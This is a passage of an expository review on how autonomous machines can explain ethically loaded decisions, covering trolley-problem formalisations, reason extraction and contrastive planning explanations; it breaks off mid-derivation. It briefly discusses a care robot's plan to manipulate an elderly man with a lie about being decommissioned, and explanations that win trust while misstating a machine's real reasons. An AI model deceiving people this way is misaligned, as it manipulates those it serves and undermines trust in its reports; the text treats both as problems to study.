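# Explaining the ethical decisions of autonomous machines, and what the explanations do for human understanding

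## What it means to explain a machine's ethical decision

Robots, vehicles and software agents sometimes have to choose between actions that each leave somebody worse off. A care robot may neglect one patient to reach another, and a home assistant may have to weigh its owner's privacy against her safety. Machine ethics research tries to build moral limits into such choices, while explainability research tries to equip machines to show people why they acted as they did. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) traces the first working ethical reasoner to Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech. Their "ethical governor" was a software module that could veto an autonomous weapon's use of force if that use would break the laws of war, and could explain the reasoning behind its vetoes.

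The trolley problem, the standard example of a hard moral choice, is older than any of these machines. *Early ethics* (2026), a study of moral intuition in preschool children, recounts that the philosopher Philippa Foot put it forward in 1967 and that Judith Thomson later varied it. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. Someone standing at a lever can do nothing or divert the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead. This is a moral trade-off, a choice in which every option harms someone or gives up something of moral value.

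### Three answers to "why?"

Suppose a robot pulls the lever and a bystander asks why. The robot might answer, "Because there were five people on the main track." This is a causal explanation, which states the factor that led to the decision without mentioning an alternative. Or the robot might answer, "I pulled the lever rather than leaving it alone because one person would die if I pulled it and five would die if I didn't." This is a contrastive explanation, which compares the action taken with a named alternative. Or it might answer, "If there had been six people on the side track, I would have left the lever alone." This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what in the situation would have had to be different for the machine to decide differently.

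Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse because both mention something that did not happen. A contrastive explanation compares the machine's action with another action it could have taken in the same situation. With five people on one track and one on the other, for example, the listener compares what follows from pulling the lever with what follows from leaving it alone. A counterfactual explanation describes what the machine would have done if the situation had been different.

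The literature uses the word "counterfactual" inconsistently. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, notes that some authors use it for the rejected alternative. Miller instead follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling what happened the fact and what the questioner compares it with the foil, and reserves "counterfactual" for the imagined case in which a cause was absent. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) makes nearly the same distinction. In that paper, a counterfactual explanation identifies which earlier events would have brought about the foil.

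Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. In Miller's example, a woman called Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the questioner wonders why she didn't leave the door closed, but not if the questioner wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for doing either. Similarly, "because there were five people on the main track" explains why the robot did not stand idle, but not why it pulled the lever rather than sounding a horn.

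A good contrastive answer can also be short. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) sets out Lipton's rule that the answer must cite a difference, meaning a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the foil. To explain why a picture shows a spider rather than a beetle, it is enough to mention eight legs instead of six, without describing the eyes or wings.

Most writers whom Miller surveys believe that every why-question has a foil, an alternative that the asker is comparing with what happened, even if it goes unstated. Van Bouwel and Weber are among those who disagree; they think that people who are simply curious often have no foil in mind. The dispute matters less in the lever case, because there are only two options and any listener can infer the other one from a causal explanation. When a robot has ten possible plans, the listener can't infer the foil this way.

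The usual reference for counterfactual explanations is *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which discusses automated decisions such as loans. An applicant with an income of £30,000 learns, for example, that the lender would have approved her at £45,000. The paper defines such an explanation as one that changes some of the facts that went into the decision and keeps the rest constant. Ideally it changes as little as possible, though there may be several small changes to choose from. The robot, for instance, would not have pulled the lever if the main track had been empty, or if there had been six people on the side track. A counterfactual explanation describes how the decision depends on outside facts and need not describe the system's internal workings, which is convenient when those consist of millions of numbers, but the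 listener then has to guess the rule from the example.

### Three moral principles and the values they need

A robot's moral principle is the rule by which it classifies an action or plan as permissible or impermissible. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) built a planning system around three such principles and wrote them as logical formulae that a program could check.

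In the trolley problem, a trolley is heading for five people, and a robot can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Act-deontology forbids any plan that contains an inherently bad action. Neither pulling a lever nor doing nothing is inherently bad, so a deontological robot may do either. Utilitarianism permits only plans that lead to the best achievable outcome. One death is better than five, so a utilitarian robot must pull the lever. The do-no-harm principle forbids any plan that causes a bad outcome. Pulling the lever causes one person's death, but leaving it alone does not cause the other five deaths, because the trolley was already heading for them, so a do-no-harm robot must let the five die.

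These rules don't specify which things are bad. The designers do that through the moral valuation, the good or bad value they assign to each action and outcome before applying the principle. In the trolley model of Krarup and colleagues, the five deaths have a value of −5 and the single death −1, while pulling the lever and refraining both have a value of zero. If the single death were valued at −10, the utilitarian robot would not pull the lever. The do-no-harm robot's decision would stay the same, because its rule depends only on whether an outcome is bad and who caused it. To change the deontological verdict, the designers would have to give the act of pulling a negative value.

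Two robots can share a principle and act differently, or act alike on different principles, so an explanation that names only the principle leaves out part of what produced the decision. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that ranks its moral reasons and offers the ranking as its explanation, which can also leave out something important. The agent has one reason to hurry to a drowning person and another to wait until a bridge is safe to cross. Designers could set a threshold under which waiting first and rescuing afterwards still counts as fulfilling the duty to rescue, and the agent would then detect no conflict between its duties. An explanation that listed the two reasons but not the threshold would mislead people about what the agent counts as a rescue.

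### Why the right answer does not give the machine's answer away

Miller's survey describes an imaginary program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies with high accuracy. An entomologist can predict its output without knowing how it works. If she counts eight legs in a picture, she predicts "spider". She can do this because there is a correct answer and the program nearly always gives it.

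Philosophers disagree about whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, which would kill one person to save five. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 63 per cent of 1,736 respondents accepted or leaned towards diverting the trolley and 13 per cent towards leaving it. Most of the others were undecided, found the question unclear or thought that there was no fact of the matter. The public is divided too. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81 per cent would sacrifice the one person in the lever case, but only 51 per cent would do so in the footbridge variant, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man in front of it. Countries differed considerably in how readily people accepted the sacrifice. The visitors were volunteers,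 and the researchers estimated that a third of them were young, college-educated men, so the percentages don't describe whole populations.

An observer who guesses "pull" because most people would choose it has only weak evidence about which rule the manufacturer installed. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) reports that language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, endorsed fairness when judging what was right but predicted that people would act more out of loyalty. The models' own decisions followed their judgments of what was right, so anyone who had predicted those decisions from ordinary human behaviour would have been wrong in the cases where fairness and loyalty conflict.

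Someone who correctly predicts a machine's verdict may still not know the reasons for it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore compares both the moral judgments that people and language models reach and the reasons they give, such as harm, justice or a broken promise. In the trolley problem, a deontological robot and a utilitarian robot may both pull the lever, the first because pulling levers is not inherently bad and the second because five lives outweigh one. They disagree in the footbridge case, because the deontological robot's rules class pushing a man to his death as inherently bad.

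This is also why a purely technical explanation is not enough. A log might show that the robot detected five people on one track and one on the other, computed a score for each option and sent a signal to the lever motor. Even if every line were true, the bystander would still not know what the robot had counted as bad or which rule it had applied. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) offers one way to describe what is missing. It notes that people explain why an act is right overall by pointing to considerations in its favour, as when someone says that a donation to Doctors Without Borders is right because people are dying. Dennis and Fisher observe that drivers tolerate a satnav that picks a strange route without explanation, but are less likely to tolerate a system that violates their privacy and cannot explain why.

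### The case for joining machine ethics with explainability

In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) argue that even a machine that behaves well enough needs explanations once it has incomplete information. They imagine a hospital robot that looks after up to three patients in separate rooms. Travel drains its battery, and at each decision it can either answer a request or go and recharge. A request may be for a glass of water or for resuscitation. The designers withhold the urgency of requests from the robot because patients would otherwise be tempted to mark everything as urgent, so it has to work with probabilities.

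Suppose the robot has enough power to revive a dying patient but not enough to reach its charger afterwards. If further emergencies are likely, a calculation of expected benefit can favour driving away to recharge. Baum and colleagues say that at least some ethicists would want the robot to stay. They add that even those who disagree should not want to build a robot that leaves, because people who saw it abandon a dying patient would not come to trust it. They conclude that designers need explicit moral rules that exclude some options outright.

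Such rules refer to the true state of the ward ("if the task is urgent, answer the request"), which the robot doesn't know, so it will sometimes do the morally worse thing even when nothing is wrong with its rules. An onlooker who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether the robot made an unlucky guess or followed a bad principle, but can find out from an explanation.

They propose that the robot decide by weighing arguments. For each situation it considers possible and each rule that applies there, the robot forms an argument for the options the rule permits. It weights each argument by multiplying the probability of the situation by the importance of the rule. The robot adds up these weights to get each option's moral weight, adds the option's expected practical value, and picks the option with the highest total. An option with a moral weight of 18 and a practical value of 3 (21 in total)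 is therefore chosen over one with 10 of each (20 in total). The robot stores the arguments, which also serve as its explanation.

This approach is attractive because the explanation comes from the process that made the decision. Baum and colleagues concede that if engineers had to reconstruct the arguments afterwards for a system with hidden workings, the result might be a rationalisation that misses the true reasons. The weighing can also let a likely but minor concern override an unlikely emergency, so nobody can guarantee that the robot will always attempt a rescue. The researchers leave open how to turn the stored arguments into something a nurse could use, and they tested nothing on users. If a good explanation can lead people to trust a robot that guessed wrong, as they suggest, it might also lead them to place some trust in the robot that left one patient in order to save three later.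 Onlookers' distrust would then be a weaker reason against building that robot.

In *Unlocking the Potential of Machine Ethics with Explainability*, Speith (2024) argues that explanations can reduce the risks critics see in machine ethics, as well as support trust. Moral rules written into a machine can contain errors or be tampered with, and explanations help developers find the source. If the machine performs badly on moral questions, explanations show which part needs adjusting. They also make it easier to say who is responsible for an outcome, and they return some control to people whom a morally corrective machine might otherwise leave less competent. Speith also lists the danger that a machine imposes one culture's values on another, but does not count it among the risks that explanations chiefly reduce. That seems right, since a person can understand a foreign rule and still have to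 live under it. Machine ethics can also help explainability, because a machine's moral constraints can supply the content of its explanations. Speith's short paper supports these claims with argument and offers no experiments.

### Understanding, judging and trusting

People who call for explanations often want to understand the machine, judge it and trust it. Understanding a machine means having a mental model of how it decides that is good enough to predict what it will do in a new case. Judging it means deciding whether it acted acceptably, and trusting it means being willing to rely on it.

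Understanding a robot is separate from approving of its decisions or trusting it. A bystander may fully understand the do-no-harm robot, predict that it will let the five die, and condemn it for doing so. Another may trust the robot that pulled the lever because he would have pulled it himself, with no idea which rule it follows. Krarup and colleagues asked people to predict a robot's verdict "irrespective of your own moral judgment", because otherwise the answers might have measured the participants' ethics instead of their understanding of the robot's.

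Judging a decision depends partly on understanding it. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) argues that people may know what a machine believes and what goal it pursues without knowing its intentions, unless it can explain itself. Wachter and colleagues likewise want explanations to help people understand a decision and to give them grounds for contesting it. Their third aim, showing people what to change to get a better result next time, suits a loan applicant but is of little use to the person on the side track in a trolley problem.

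Trust is the aim most likely to conflict with the other two. Miller observes that if a machine's explanations are meant to win trust, a less accurate but more convincing account may work better than a true one. A justification, which tells people why a decision was good, need not describe how the machine reached it. If the do-no-harm robot pulled the lever only because a faulty sensor showed the side track as empty, it could still tell the bystander that five lives are worth more than one. The bystander might approve, and would then wrongly expect the robot to pull the lever again once the sensor worked.

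## Deriving the reasons for a moral verdict and comparing it with an alternative

When a robot's moral principle is a logical formula, a program can work out which facts made the formula true or false and give those facts as the explanation. Lindner and Möllney (2019), in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, did this for single actions using HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library that stores several ethical principles as formulae. Krarup and colleagues (2022) applied the method to plans of several actions and added a way to answer people who ask why the robot didn't do something else.

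### The planning model and the three formulae

A planner is a program that searches for a plan, which is a sequence of actions that a robot can carry out from a starting state and that ends with a goal fulfilled. Its planning model consists of variables, actions, the starting state and the goal. Each variable is a statement that can be true or false, and a state specifies whether each one is true. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it brings about. An action changes only what its effects mention.

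Krarup and colleagues model the trolley problem with three variables: "five will die", "one will die" and "done". At the start, only "five will die" is true. The goal is for "done" to become true, so that standing by also counts as a plan. The action *refrain* makes "done" true and changes nothing else. The action *pull* makes "done" and "one will die" true and "five will die" false. Neither action has preconditions.

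The moral valuation is a utility function u, which gives a number to every action and every fact. An action or fact is bad if its number is negative, neutral if it is zero and good if it is positive. (The 2019 and 2022 papers both print the inequality for "bad" the wrong way round, but the meaning is clear from their examples.) Designers may call an action neutral even if all its effects are bad, because under some principles an action's moral value doesn't depend on its effects. The utility of a state is the sum of the utilities of the facts in it.

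The three principles then become conditions that a program can check on a plan a₁, a₂, …, aₙ. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

- Act-deontology: ¬Bad(a₁) ∧ ¬Bad(a₂) ∧ … ∧ ¬Bad(aₙ).
- Utilitarianism: u(final state) ≥ u(s) for every state s that the robot could reach.
- Do-no-harm: Bad(p) → ¬Caused(p) for every fact p that holds at the end.

Caused(p) means that p holds in the final state and that at least one action in the plan had p as an effect.

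In the lever case, the five people's survival is worth +5 and their deaths −5, while the single person's survival is worth +1 and death −1. If the lever is pulled, the five live and the one dies, which is worth 5 − 1 = +4. If it is not pulled, the five die and the one lives, which is worth −5 + 1 = −4. Utilitarianism therefore permits pulling the lever and forbids refraining.

The do-no-harm formula doesn't use these totals. It is false after the robot pulls the lever, because "one will die" is true, bad (its value is below zero) and an effect of *pull*. It is true after the robot refrains, because "five will die" is true and bad but isn't an effect of *refrain*.

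| Principle | Pull (+4) | Refrain (−4) |
|---|---|---|
| Act-deontology | Permissible: not bad in itself | Permissible: not bad in itself |
| Utilitarianism | Permissible: best reachable state | Impermissible: a better state is reachable |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible: causes one death | Permissible: causes no death |

The idea of judging whole plans comes from Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel's *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019). They point out that a utilitarian check on each action separately would forbid a step that temporarily makes things worse, even if a much better outcome depends on it.

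Their do-no-harm principle has a stricter test of causation than the 2022 version. Under their omission test, a plan causes a harm if leaving out some of its actions would lead to an ending without that harm. In their trolley model, pulling only moves the lever, and the trolley then rolls on and kills the man. His death still counts as caused by the pull, because he would live without it. The 2022 test covers only the listed effects of the robot's own actions, so the designers have to add the death to the effects of *pull* by hand. It can also count a harm against the robot that would have happened anyway. If the man on the side track were already certain to die, his death would still be an effect of *pull* and the 2022 principle would still forbid pulling, whereas under the omission test the robot would not have caused his death.

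### From a verdict to its reasons

Suppose a plan has three actions, of which a₁ is good and a₂ and a₃ are bad. The deontological formula ¬Bad(a₁) ∧ ¬Bad(a₂) ∧ ¬Bad(a₃) is then false. To find out why, the program lists the smallest sets of statements that would each make the formula false, which are {Bad(a₁)}, {Bad(a₂)} and {Bad(a₃)}. It removes the first because a₁ is good. The other two are the sufficient reasons for the verdict, and the robot can cite either one, for example by saying that the plan is impermissible because a₂ is bad.

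If someone took that answer as advice and replaced a₂, the plan would still be impermissible because of a₃. The program therefore also looks for a smallest set that shares at least one member with every sufficient reason (a minimal hitting set). Here that set is {Bad(a₂), Bad(a₃)}. Krarup and colleagues call this set the necessary reasons, and the robot can now say that the plan is impermissible because a₂ and a₃ are bad.

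The word "necessary" is a little misleading here. The verdict requires at least one of a₂ and a₃ to be bad, but it doesn't depend on either one in particular, since the other would be enough. Lindner and Möllney's version makes this explicit by joining the parts of a necessary reason with "or". The English sentence uses "and" instead, so a listener might think the plan was rejected only because it contained both bad actions, and wrongly expect the robot to accept a plan with just one of them.

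A sufficient reason can also have more than one part. Do-no-harm forbids pulling the lever because the man's death is bad and pulling causes it, and neither fact is enough alone. The verdict would change if either were false, so each fact by itself is a minimal hitting set. Necessary reasons therefore show what would have to be different for the verdict to change.

Lindner and Möllney use a version of the trolley problem to show how much the method can shorten an explanation. There is one person on each track, and the robot lets the trolley run on and kill person 1. The do-no-harm formula for this choice contains eight basic statements, because the program has to check whether each person's death and each person's survival is bad and whether refraining causes it. Two sufficient reasons hold. One is that refraining causes neither the death of person 1 nor the survival of person 2. The other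 is that refraining doesn't cause the death of person 1 and the survival of person 2 isn't bad. Both are correct, but people don't explain their choices this way. Lindner and Möllney therefore look for a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one, an idea adapted from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. Only one reason qualifies here, so the robot says that refraining is permissible because it doesn't cause the death of person 1.

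They keep this sentence short partly by leaving out the statement that the death of person 1 is bad. That statement is true in the situation anyway, and they thought it would sound strange as a condition. They concede that a hearer who doesn't know the principle, or what the robot counts as bad, may still ask why causing a death matters.

The shortcut also fails when there are too many reasons. If pulling the lever would kill two people, either death would be enough to forbid it. Each sufficient reason concerns one death, while each necessary reason covers both, so no necessary reason is part of a sufficient one. The robot must then use one of the other two kinds of reason. The 2022 system avoids this problem by always using necessary reasons.

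More complicated principles can give a robot several kinds of reasons. Lindner and colleagues formalise the principle of double effect, which permits a plan if it contains no bad action, has at least one good goal and no bad one, uses no harm as a means and leaves more good than bad at the end. In the footbridge case, where the robot would have to push a man in front of the trolley, the plan breaks two of these conditions. Pushing counts as a bad action because the designers have given it a negative value, and the man's death is a means of saving the five. The program tests whether the death is a means by deleting it from the effects of pushing. The five then no longer survive, because only the man's body on the track stops the trolley. In the lever case, the five survive even when the death is deleted, so the death is a side effect and the principle permits pulling the lever.

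Reasons of this kind take longer to compute. Lindner and Möllney report that explaining a double-effect verdict took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, even for the trolley problem with one person on each track. Their program lists every sufficient reason, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

### Turning a question into a constraint

So far the program has explained the verdict on a single plan. To answer "why A rather than B?" it also needs a plan that contains B, and the person asking may not have a complete one in mind. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, solved this for non-moral planning. They first collected questions from 15 people who saw plans in three settings. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why", and about 90 per cent asked why the plan had one feature rather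 than another. The most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan included an action instead of leaving it out, and another 35 questions asked why it used one action rather than another at a particular point.

The method treats the foil as a constraint φ on the planner, a condition that a plan either meets or fails, such as "the plan doesn't contain this action". Adding φ to the planning model Π gives a restricted model, written Π × φ. Every plan for the restricted model is also a plan for the original one and meets φ. The same planner then solves the restricted model, and the user compares the new plan with the old.

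In one example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, move two pallets in about 20 time units. A user who doubts that Jerry should drive along a certain stretch can ask why the plan includes it. The planner then restricts its model to exclude that stretch and looks for a new plan, so the user can see how much worse the alternative would be. The user can then ask another question about either the restricted model or the original one. The researchers don't assume that the user will end up agreeing with the planner. She may conclude that its model is wrong and keep the plan she had in mind.

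This works only if the user and the planner share a vocabulary. If the designers gave the trolley robot only the actions *pull* and *refrain*, the system can't construct a comparison for a bystander who asks why the robot didn't sound a horn, because no constraint can refer to an action that isn't in the model. The bystander may well care most about an option that the designers never thought of.

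*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) used an earlier form of this technique to compare plans morally. Its example comes from the film *Robot & Frank*. A care robot is trying to get Frank, an elderly man, to exercise. It can beg him, or exploit his affection by lying that it will be decommissioned unless he stays healthy. The designers have given begging a value of zero and lying a negative value.

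An explanation problem in this system consists of the planning model, the planner's plan, the user's suggestion and an ethical principle. Suppose the planner proposes lying to Frank, and a human moderator suggests begging him instead and chooses deontology as the principle. The program restricts the model so that any plan must include begging and leave out lying, solves it, and checks that the new plan also works in the original model. A separate module evaluates both plans by the principle. It returns Bad(lying to Frank) for the first and ¬Bad(begging Frank) for the second, and the program combines these reasons into one sentence. The moderator learns that the first plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, and that the second is permissible because begging him is not.

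This compares the two plans well, but it doesn't explain why the robot was going to lie. The system is a wrapper around an existing planner, and the moderator supplies the moral principle after the planner has finished. The planner may have returned the plan with the lie only because it found that plan first.

### Building the principle into the search

The 2022 system also makes the moral principle part of the constraint, so the planner looks for a plan that contains what the user asked about and that the principle permits. Each of the three principles needs its own kind of restriction.

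For deontology, the program deletes every bad action from the model. It deletes nothing in the lever case, but it deletes *push* in the footbridge case, so the planner has to find a plan that doesn't use it.

For do-no-harm, the program adds a flag, initially off, for every harm in the model. Any action that causes the harm turns its flag on, and any action that removes the harm turns the flag off. The program also extends the goal to require that, for each harm, either the harm is absent at the end or its flag is off. A plan may therefore cause damage and repair it, or leave existing damage, but it may not end with damage the robot caused. In the construction as Krarup and colleagues print it, only variables that are bad when true get a flag, so designers have to list a harm as "patient injured" and not as the negation of "patient well".

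Utilitarianism is harder because whether a plan is permissible depends on everything the robot could have achieved instead. The program lists all subsets of the variables and treats each one as a possible final state, in which the variables in the subset are true and the others are false. It first gives the planner the goal of reaching the state with the highest utility. If the planner can't reach it, the program tries the next best. The lever case has three variables, so there are eight possible states. Nobody dies in the best two, which are worth +6 each, but the planner can't reach either. In the third, worth +4, the one person dies and "done" is true. The search stops there because *pull* reaches that state.

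Three variables give only eight possible states, but ten give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. In the worst case, the planner has to try to reach every one. If the best state it can reach leaves the robot's task undone, the program reports that no permissible plan exists, because completing the task would make the world worse than the robot could have left it.

The program also has to apply the two halves of the constraint in the right order. Suppose a user asks a utilitarian robot why it didn't refrain. If the program first removes every plan except refraining and then searches for the best reachable state, it finds one worth −4 and wrongly approves refraining as the best option. If it first sets the goal as the best state overall, worth +4, it correctly finds that refraining can't reach it. The order makes no difference for deontology or do-no-harm, because under those principles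 the verdict on a plan doesn't depend on the alternatives.

Krarup and colleagues state two soundness results: every plan that the planner finds in a restricted model is also a plan for the original model, and every such plan satisfies the principle. They also state a weak completeness result, that if the restricted model has no plan, the original has no permissible one. A failed search therefore shows that no permissible plan exists only if the planner has ruled out every possibility. Real planners have limited time and memory, as noted in the 2021 paper, so they may stop before doing that.

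Lindner and colleagues studied how hard it is to check an existing plan against different moral principles. Deontology requires only one pass through the actions. Checking a plan against utilitarianism is, in the worst case, as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has a solution. Their omission test for do-no-harm falls in between, but a program may have to try every combination of actions that the robot could have left out.

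Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, a student project supervised by two of them, measured how much computing time the omission test takes. In the test puzzles, a player pushes crates around a maze and may run over a cat or cause a train crash. In one puzzle, an ordinary planner found a five-step solution that killed the cat in a few thousandths of a second. A solution that harmed nobody took 22 steps. Three of five moral search methods found it in less than a second, and the other two did not finish within the one-hour limit. Benninger then added a train crash that the player couldn't prevent. Only two methods now finished within the hour, taking 12 to 14 minutes. Almost every state now contained a harm, so a program that checked as it searched had to keep working out whether the player had caused it. A 22-step plan also has more than four million versions with some steps left out.

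The 2022 restriction replaces those partial versions with one flag per harm. That seems reasonable for a robot that has to answer questions while people wait, but it prevents the method from recognising harm that the robot causes indirectly.

### The conductor's two questions

Krarup and colleagues illustrate the complete procedure with a railway conductor whose planning system follows the do-no-harm principle and recommends not pulling the lever. The conductor doesn't see why the system would let five people die instead of one, so he asks why it recommends this rather than pulling the lever, and selects do-no-harm as the principle he wants to understand.

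The program turns this into the constraint that the plan must include pulling the lever and satisfy do-no-harm. No plan meets both conditions, so the program drops the do-no-harm condition and solves the model again, which yields the plan *pull*. This plan is impermissible, but the program needs it to show the conductor what is wrong with pulling the lever.

The program now derives the reasons for both verdicts. Refraining is permissible because of ¬Caused(five will die), and pulling is impermissible because of Caused(one will die). The program then takes the difference between the two sets of reasons and writes that the conductor could refrain, which do-no-harm permits because he wouldn't cause the five deaths, or pull, which do-no-harm forbids because he would cause the one.

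The subtraction removes nothing here, since the two sets have no reason in common. It would matter if both plans for Frank also involved taking money from his wallet. The theft would count against both plans, so the program would remove it and leave the lie as the answer to a contrastive question. But a moderator who heard only this difference might think the begging plan was acceptable. The sentence therefore also has to state the verdict on each plan, as the system's sentences do.

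Some principles can forbid every option available to the user. Lindner and colleagues formalise a rule, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that forbids any plan ending in harm that another plan could have prevented. In the trolley problem, either choice leads to a preventable death, so the rule forbids both. A contrastive explanation can then show the user only what is wrong with each option, and the robot needs some other way to decide.

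The conductor, still dissatisfied, asks the same question but selects utilitarianism this time. The planner finds that pulling the lever satisfies utilitarianism. According to the new answer, not pulling the lever is permissible under do-no-harm because he wouldn't cause the five deaths, and pulling it is permissible under utilitarianism because saving five lives is better than saving one. The conductor agrees with the second verdict and decides to pull the lever.

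This answer compares verdicts that come from different principles. It omits that do-no-harm forbids pulling the lever and that utilitarianism forbids refraining, which is why the two principles conflict. Each half of the answer names its principle, but the conductor can't learn from it which one the planning system follows. The omission may matter little here, because he makes the decision himself. A bystander who questioned an autonomous robot in this way would hear that both actions are permissible. That is the deontological robot's verdict, not the verdict of a robot governed by either principle in the answer. The bystander might then expect the robot to pull the lever next time.

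The system could avoid this by first judging both actions by the robot's own principle, and then presenting the utilitarian verdicts as those a different robot would reach. When Krarup and colleagues tested their explanations on people, each participant read about only one principle, so the study doesn't show how people would understand the mixed answer.

### What the reasons leave out

An explanation is faithful if it states what actually produced the decision. Reasons derived in this way are faithful to the moral verdict by construction, because the program computes both from the same formula. But they don't always fully explain the robot's choice. A deontological robot is permitted either to pull the lever or to leave it alone. If it pulls and someone asks why it didn't refrain, it can only answer that neither pulling nor refraining is bad in itself, which doesn't explain why it chose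 one over the other. Whatever made the robot pull, perhaps the order in which the planner tried its actions, is not part of the moral formula. Krarup and colleagues accept in their 2021 paper that model restriction can't directly answer questions about the planning process.

Lindner and Möllney illustrate a related problem with an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker. A person who visits a friend in hospital could explain the visit by saying that it isn't bad, or that it does no harm. Either may be true, but the friend would hope to hear that the visitor cares about him. People often want to know the reasons in favor of an action, and its permissibility shows only that nothing ruled it out.

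The sentences also leave out the moral valuation. Suppose one robot values the death of a person on the side track at −1 and another at −8, with all the other values the same. For the second robot, pulling the lever leads to 5 − 8 = −3, which is still better than −4 for refraining. Both robots pull, and both can explain that saving five lives is better than saving one. Now put two people on the side track. The first robot gets 5 − 2 = +3 for pulling and −5 + 2 = −3 for refraining, so it pulls. The second gets 5 − 16 = −11 for pulling and the same −3 for refraining, so it refrains. A listener could not have predicted this difference from the explanation. The robot could report its values, but somebody would have to decide how to do so without overwhelming the listener with a value for every fact in the model.

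A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the world. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that in HERA people have to build the robot's causal model in advance, and that the robot can't revise it when it gets new information. If a buffer on the side track would stop the trolley before it reached the man, a robot whose model lacks the buffer will still explain that pulling the lever causes his death. Listeners who know about the buffer can see from this explanation where the robot went wrong, but others have no reason to doubt it.

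Mistakes in the valuation can be harder to correct than mistakes about buffers. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) argues that current formal approaches either forbid surgery as a harm or need people to add an exception, and proposes a logic that takes the purpose of an action into account. If a lasting scar has a negative value, the do-no-harm formula forbids an operation that causes one, even if the patient will die without it. The robot's explanation, that operating would cause the scar, is correct. The designers could permit the operation by giving scars a value of zero, but the formula would then also permit the robot to scar people for no reason.

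## Explaining how competing objectives were weighed

A robot that delivers parcels in an office building may weigh its objectives without any moral principle. Its designers assign a numerical penalty to each thing they want less of, such as delay, collisions with people or intrusion into private rooms, and the robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected total. If someone asks why it took a longer route, a program can't derive the reasons from a formula for what is permissible, because the robot has no such formula. Answering that the route had the lowest expected penalty would explain little, since the robot chooses every plan on that basis.

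*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a method for giving such robots a better answer. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P and a cost function C. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. C(s, a) is the cost of performing a in s. Because the robot can't know in advance which states it will reach, the solution is a policy π, which specifies an action for every state.

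The cost is a weighted sum, C(s, a) = k₁Q₁(s, a) + k₂Q₂(s, a) + …, where each Q measures one objective in its own units and each k is a positive weight. To explain a policy, the program also needs the expected total for each objective separately:

Jᵢ(s) = Qᵢ(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) Jᵢ(s′), summed over all next states s′.

The expected number of future collisions is therefore the number expected in the next step plus the number expected from the state that follows.

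Time can be measured in minutes and collisions can be counted, but intrusiveness has no natural scale, so the designers assign penalties, such as a higher one for driving through a private area than through a semi-private one. A total of seven penalty points would mean nothing to a listener, so the robot reports that it expects to be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two. Many other moral harms, such as lost dignity, also have no natural unit. Reporting only a total for them would hide the judgment the designers made when they set the penalties.

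### Finding what the robot gave up

Suppose the robot has two routes to choose from, and the weights are 1 per minute, 50 per expected collision and 2 per intrusion. An expected 0.02 collisions means an average of two collisions per hundred journeys.

| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Intrusions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.02 | 1 | 12 + 1 + 2 = 15 |
| B | 8 | 0.10 | 2 | 8 + 5 + 4 = 17 |

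To explain why the robot takes route A, the program takes each objective in turn and looks for a policy that does better on it. For travel time, it sets a target somewhat below route A's 12 minutes, reduces time's weight to a small value, and finds the policy with the lowest remaining cost that meets the target. This policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy is better in one respect without being worse in another, so the listener doesn't hear about routes that nobody would want. If no policy beats route A on an objective, the robot reports that A is already the best possible in that respect.

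If the target is only slightly below 12 minutes, the program may find a route that saves just a few seconds, which tells a listener little, and if it is far below, no route may meet it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore let the program miss the target at a penalty, as long as the alternative still improves on the robot's plan. They leave open how to set the penalty, and suggest that the target could come from a user's question. They also exclude policies that choose randomly between actions, because these are harder to describe and less suitable for a journey the robot makes only once.

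The program then fills in a sentence template. In this example, the robot would explain that it could arrive 4 minutes sooner by taking route B, but that this would add 0.08 expected collisions and one intrusion, which the time saved does not justify. This explanation is contrastive, but the program chooses the foil, whereas in the planning system of Krarup and colleagues the user's question supplies it. The trade-off method may therefore leave a question about a particular corridor unanswered, but it shows users who don't know the alternatives which ones would improve one objective at the expense of another.

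### One comparison gives one bound

How much can a listener work out about the weights? Let a minute count as 1, a collision as w and an intrusion as v. The robot prefers A to B if

12 + 0.02w + v < 8 + 0.10w + 2v, which simplifies to 0.08w + v > 4.

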